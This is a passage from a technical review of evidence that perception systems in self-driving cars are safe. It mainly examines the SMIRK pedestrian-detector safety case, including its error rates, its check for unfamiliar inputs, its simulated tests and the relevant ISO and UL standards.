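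Xu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline*, replaced one part of their system at a time in 100 simulated crossings of an intersection. The full system had no collisions. Assigning the other car a random intention led to collisions in 29 crossings, but this tested the effect of false information rather than missing uncertainty. A more direct test reduced the stated uncertainty about both cars' positions by supplying nearly perfect position measurements. This led to 5 collisions in 100 crossings, but the difference from the full system could still be due to chance.

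### Real robots

Comparisons on real robots are scarce and small. Xu and colleagues ran their system on wheeled robots in four scenarios without a collision, but they did not run a version that ignored uncertainty, and a motion-capture system supplied the positions. *ColNav* (2026) used the robot's own perception. A small car had to avoid one fixed obstacle and one moving at 0.8 m/s, with five trials for each of two planners. Both planners took uncertainty into account, so the trials can't show what it contributed. The more conservative planner passed closer to an obstacle because its early detour round the moving one led it near the fixed one.

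The quadruped experiment with real chairs compared whole-room with averaged calibration, and it is stronger evidence that the calibration method matters on hardware. However, both versions used a margin, so the experiment did not test the effect of having one. None of these studies tested a full-size road vehicle with and without an uncertainty estimate.

Sample size is one obstacle to such a test. With five runs per planner, only a difference as large as four collisions against none would be unlikely to arise by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the collision rate from 10% to 5%, researchers would need about 435 runs per planner. They would need many more at the far lower collision rates of ordinary driving.

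## A published safety case for a learned pedestrian detector

Road tests are rarely large enough to show that a perception system is safe, so engineers have to combine several weaker kinds of evidence. A safety case explains how this evidence fits together. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a specified environment.

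Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case for a learned pedestrian detector in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, and believe it was the first fully transparent one of its kind. The detector is part of SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. Anyone can download the code, the images and the safety argument. RISE, the Swedish research institute that hosts the code, forbids its use in real vehicles. The safety case covers only the learned part and assumes everything else meets ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics.

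### From a hazard to a test result

When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, which Borg and colleagues trained from scratch. If YOLOv5 detects a pedestrian, a second network checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data, and a set of rules rejects physical impossibilities such as a flying pedestrian. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

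The argument follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York that prescribes 34 documents in six stages. Its top claim is that the pedestrian recognition component meets its safety requirements within the stated operating conditions. Smaller claims support this one, and documents such as test reports support those. For a missed pedestrian, the chain runs as follows:

1. Hazard: SMIRK fails to brake for a pedestrian, who may die.
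2. System requirement: SMIRK brakes if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
3. Detector requirement: the detector recognises the pedestrian whenever the radar predicts a collision within four seconds. Among other limits, it may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
4. Data requirements: the images show every type of pedestrian in the operating conditions, from all angles, at 10 to 100 metres and with different degrees of occlusion.
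5. Evidence: miss rates on images kept out of development, and simulated drives.

The other hazard is ghost braking, in which the car brakes hard for something that isn't a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues judged that a driver can usually brake for a pedestrian that SMIRK misses but cannot counteract sudden braking. The second network is meant to prevent ghost braking.

The chain is easy to follow, but it doesn't show that missing 7% of pedestrians is safe enough. Borg and colleagues took the requirement of 93% accuracy from an example in the AMLAS guidance and adapted other limits from earlier research, rather than deriving them from an acceptable accident rate. They then checked the 93% in simulation.

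### What the operating conditions exclude

SMIRK is meant for single-lane asphalt roads with clear markings, running through open green fields, at up to 70 km/h. Borg and colleagues deliberately chose ideal conditions to keep the safety case manageable. They exclude most of the situations in which cameras have trouble:

- Occlusion: there are no other vehicles or objects, so nothing can hide a pedestrian. A partial view occurs only when the edge of the image cuts the pedestrian off.
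- Lighting and weather: the sky is clear and the sun is overhead. This rules out night, low sun, rain, fog, snow and dirt on the lens.
- Appearance and movement: at most one pedestrian is present, upright, and either standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. The simulator offers eight figures. The only child is a boy and the only road worker is a man.

The Santa Monica collision and the Tesla crashes in glare or fog would all fall outside these limits.

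### Required and measured error rates

Engineers who had not worked on the detector tested it on 208,884 images. The images showed cubes, pyramids and three figures that were not in the training data: a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. A detection counted as correct if the overlap between the predicted box and the true box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered.

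| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the unfamiliar-input check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct detections per image, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% (3% in the test report) | 0.13% | 2.3% |

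Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but the last row casts doubt on this. The requirement is that 99% of sequences have no more than one miss, so at most 1% can fail. The test report allows 3% and doesn't explain the difference. The complete system fails on 2.3% of sequences, which is within the test report's limit but above the requirement's.

The low overall miss rate also hides a weakness at the edge of the picture, where pedestrians enter or leave the view. The detector missed the pedestrian in 165 (16%) of the 1,031 images where the pedestrian touched the edge. Its total for all images of pedestrians within 50 metres was also 165 misses. These are almost certainly the same misses, because a pedestrian crossing the road reaches the edge of the view only when close to the car. If so, the detector missed nobody in the other 86,000 or so pedestrian images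 at that range.

### The check that rejects unfamiliar inputs

The second network is an autoencoder that compresses the part of the image inside the detected box by about 97% and then reconstructs it. A large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar object, so if the average squared error exceeds 0.004, SMIRK rejects the detection and doesn't brake. It skips the check for objects closer than 10 metres, where the results were unreliable.

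The check rejected every test cube and pyramid within 80 metres, and without it SMIRK would have exceeded its limit on false detections. But it also rejected 2,762 correctly detected pedestrians, all within 50 metres. It can't recover a pedestrian the detector missed, so it can only add to the misses.

In the published results, the construction worker, the only man in these images, accounted for 2,546 of the 2,762 rejections, the child for 203 and the woman for 13. If he appeared in a third of the images within 50 metres, SMIRK missed him in 8 to 9% of that third, above the 7% limit. The autoencoder may have rejected him because of his clothing, since the training images showed only people in casual and business clothes. Borg and colleagues singled out children as the most difficult group and showed that SMIRK met the main requirements for them. They did not show this for the worker, although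 road workers are among the people a car is most likely to meet on foot on a country road.

SMIRK also keeps rejecting any object it has rejected once, so a single bad image can prevent braking for the rest of the approach.

### 38 simulated scenarios

To test the whole system, Borg and colleagues divided distance, speed, crossing angle and other conditions into a few ranges each. This gave 2,430 combinations for pedestrians. They chose 25 of these as scenarios so that every pair of ranges occurred together at least once. Another 13 scenarios had a sphere, cube, cone or pyramid on a collision course. They then repeated all 38 with random changes of up to 10%.

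SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. It never braked for the shapes, and it also passed the repeated tests. SMIRK passes a pedestrian test if it starts to brake, even if it doesn't avoid the collision.

In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away. The car was going 16 m/s and hit the pedestrian at 15.99 m/s. If it had braked at 8 m/s² from the start and the pedestrian had run at 3 m/s, the impact speed would have been about 3 m/s. SMIRK must therefore have started braking very late, yet the results show no delay between the radar's warning and the braking. The warning may have come late, which this measure of delay would not include.

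The researchers chose the 25 scenarios to cover combinations of conditions rather than to reflect how often each occurs, so the scenarios aren't a random sample of encounters. Even if they were, 25 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 11% at the 95% confidence level. Supporting a failure rate below 1% at that level would take about 299 independent encounters without a failure.

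### Three misses in a row

The crash rate depends on whether a detector repeatedly misses the same pedestrian, as well as on its miss rate per image. Suppose two detectors each miss 3% of images. The first misses isolated images, which at SMIRK's ten images a second delays braking by a tenth of a second, or about 2 metres at 70 km/h. The second misses 3% of pedestrians throughout the approach and never brakes for them. To calculate a crash rate from a miss rate per approach, we would also need to know how often pedestrians step in front of the car and how often the driver reacts in time.

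Misses that share a cause weaken an argument engineers sometimes make, that a missed pedestrian will show up in the next image. With a miss rate of 10% and independent misses, the chance of missing the same person in three consecutive images is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. But if a parked van hides the pedestrian in 10% of encounters and causes every miss, the detector misses the person in all three images and the chance stays at 10%. The table adds a case in between.

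| Encounters in which an occluder hides the pedestrian in all three images | Miss rate in the other encounters | Miss rate per image | All three images missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% |

In the middle row the occluder causes only a tenth of all misses, but it makes three misses in a row about eleven times as likely. A test that reports only the miss rate per image can't distinguish the three rows. Taking more images doesn't help while the van is in the way.

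SMIRK's misses also occur together, even though its operating conditions contain no vans. Within 80 metres the detector missed 210 pedestrians in about 152,000 images. If these misses were independent, about three of the five-image sequences would contain two or more of them, but 201 did. The requirement on five-image sequences is one of the most useful in the safety case because it limits misses that occur close together.

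Correlation also makes the test set's effective size smaller than its image count. The 202,712 pedestrian images come from 1,848 simulated scenarios, about 110 images each, and show only three people. The effective sample size for testing whether SMIRK recognises people with a new appearance is therefore closer to three than to 200,000.

### Simulated images

Borg and colleagues acknowledge that little varies in their simulated scenes except the clouds. Real roads have bins, signs, bushes and animals that a detector could mistake for a person, and a simulation includes these only if programmers add them. SMIRK learned to tell pedestrians from simple shapes only after the researchers added images of cylinders to its training data. Its good results on cubes and pyramids therefore provide little evidence of how it would perform on a real roadside.

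The radar is also simplified, with one signature for all pedestrians and another for all the shapes. Borg and colleagues cite their earlier finding that very similar scenarios can give considerably different results in two simulators. They did not test SMIRK on real images, so the size of the gap between simulation and reality is unknown. They expect the requirements to carry over to a real car better than the data and the deployment tests.

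### What the standards ask for

A detector can miss a child even when its hardware and software work as designed. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, or SOTIF), published in 2022, addresses this kind of hazard. It gives guidance on keeping the risk from inadequate specifications or performance at a reasonable level, and excludes the faults that ISO 26262 covers. It applies to emergency braking and to every level of driving automation. Its contents list includes evaluating the remaining risk, recommending whether to release the system and observing it in operation. SMIRK followed the standard's 2019 forerunner. Borg and colleagues point out that developers have to decide for themselves how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient.

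ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), appeared after SMIRK and addresses the learned component more directly. It covers errors in the output of AI systems, systematic errors and hardware errors, and describes properties that developers can use to argue that the risk is not unreasonable. A 2024 draft has clauses on choosing metrics and thresholds, deriving safety requirements and managing data. SMIRK's argument has gaps at these steps, such as the borrowed 93%. The document focuses on machine learning but does not cover deep neural networks in detail.

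UL 4600, whose development Koopman led, requires a safety case. The second edition revised the requirements for sensors and object tracking. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), assumes that the vehicle operates without human supervision, so it would apply to a driverless taxi but not to SMIRK or Tesla's supervised system.

All three documents were in force in mid-2026, but ISO listed both of its own as due for revision, with ISO/PAS 8800 listed since 10 February 2026. The third edition of UL 4600 was still the latest.

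### How far operating limits and monitoring help

One reply to these objections is that the safety case covers SMIRK only within specified operating conditions. If those conditions exclude parked vans, a van can't cause three misses in a row within them, and if they exclude fog, nobody has to show that the detector works in fog. A narrow claim with good evidence is more useful than a broad one without it, and engineers can extend the conditions as they collect more data.

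But a person or a system has to keep the car within those conditions. A real country road can have a parked van around the next bend, and the sun is not always overhead. Borg and colleagues first gave the autoencoder the whole image, which showed promise for detecting nightfall or heavy fog but could not separate simple shapes from pedestrians. The final version examines only the detected object, so it works better against ghost braking but may not reveal that the car has left its operating conditions. Borg and colleagues expect future designs to combine different parts of the image.

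A runtime monitor also needs a safe response to its alarms. When SMIRK rejects an input, it does nothing and relies on the driver, which is reasonable if the driver is watching the road. A driverless car would have to slow down or stop, and its safety case would need evidence that it does so in time.

Engineers could close part of the remaining gap by counting whole encounters instead of images, much as Farid and colleagues counted whole runs. A conformal bound calibrated on whole encounters could also serve as evidence.

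Monitoring after release can reveal conditions that nobody anticipated, and engineers must then update the safety case. Borg and colleagues suggest using SMIRK to study how engineers can do this when the operating conditions widen. Allowing a single parked van within the operating conditions would require new images of partly hidden pedestrians, new limits on consecutive misses and a rule for how fast the car may pass the van.
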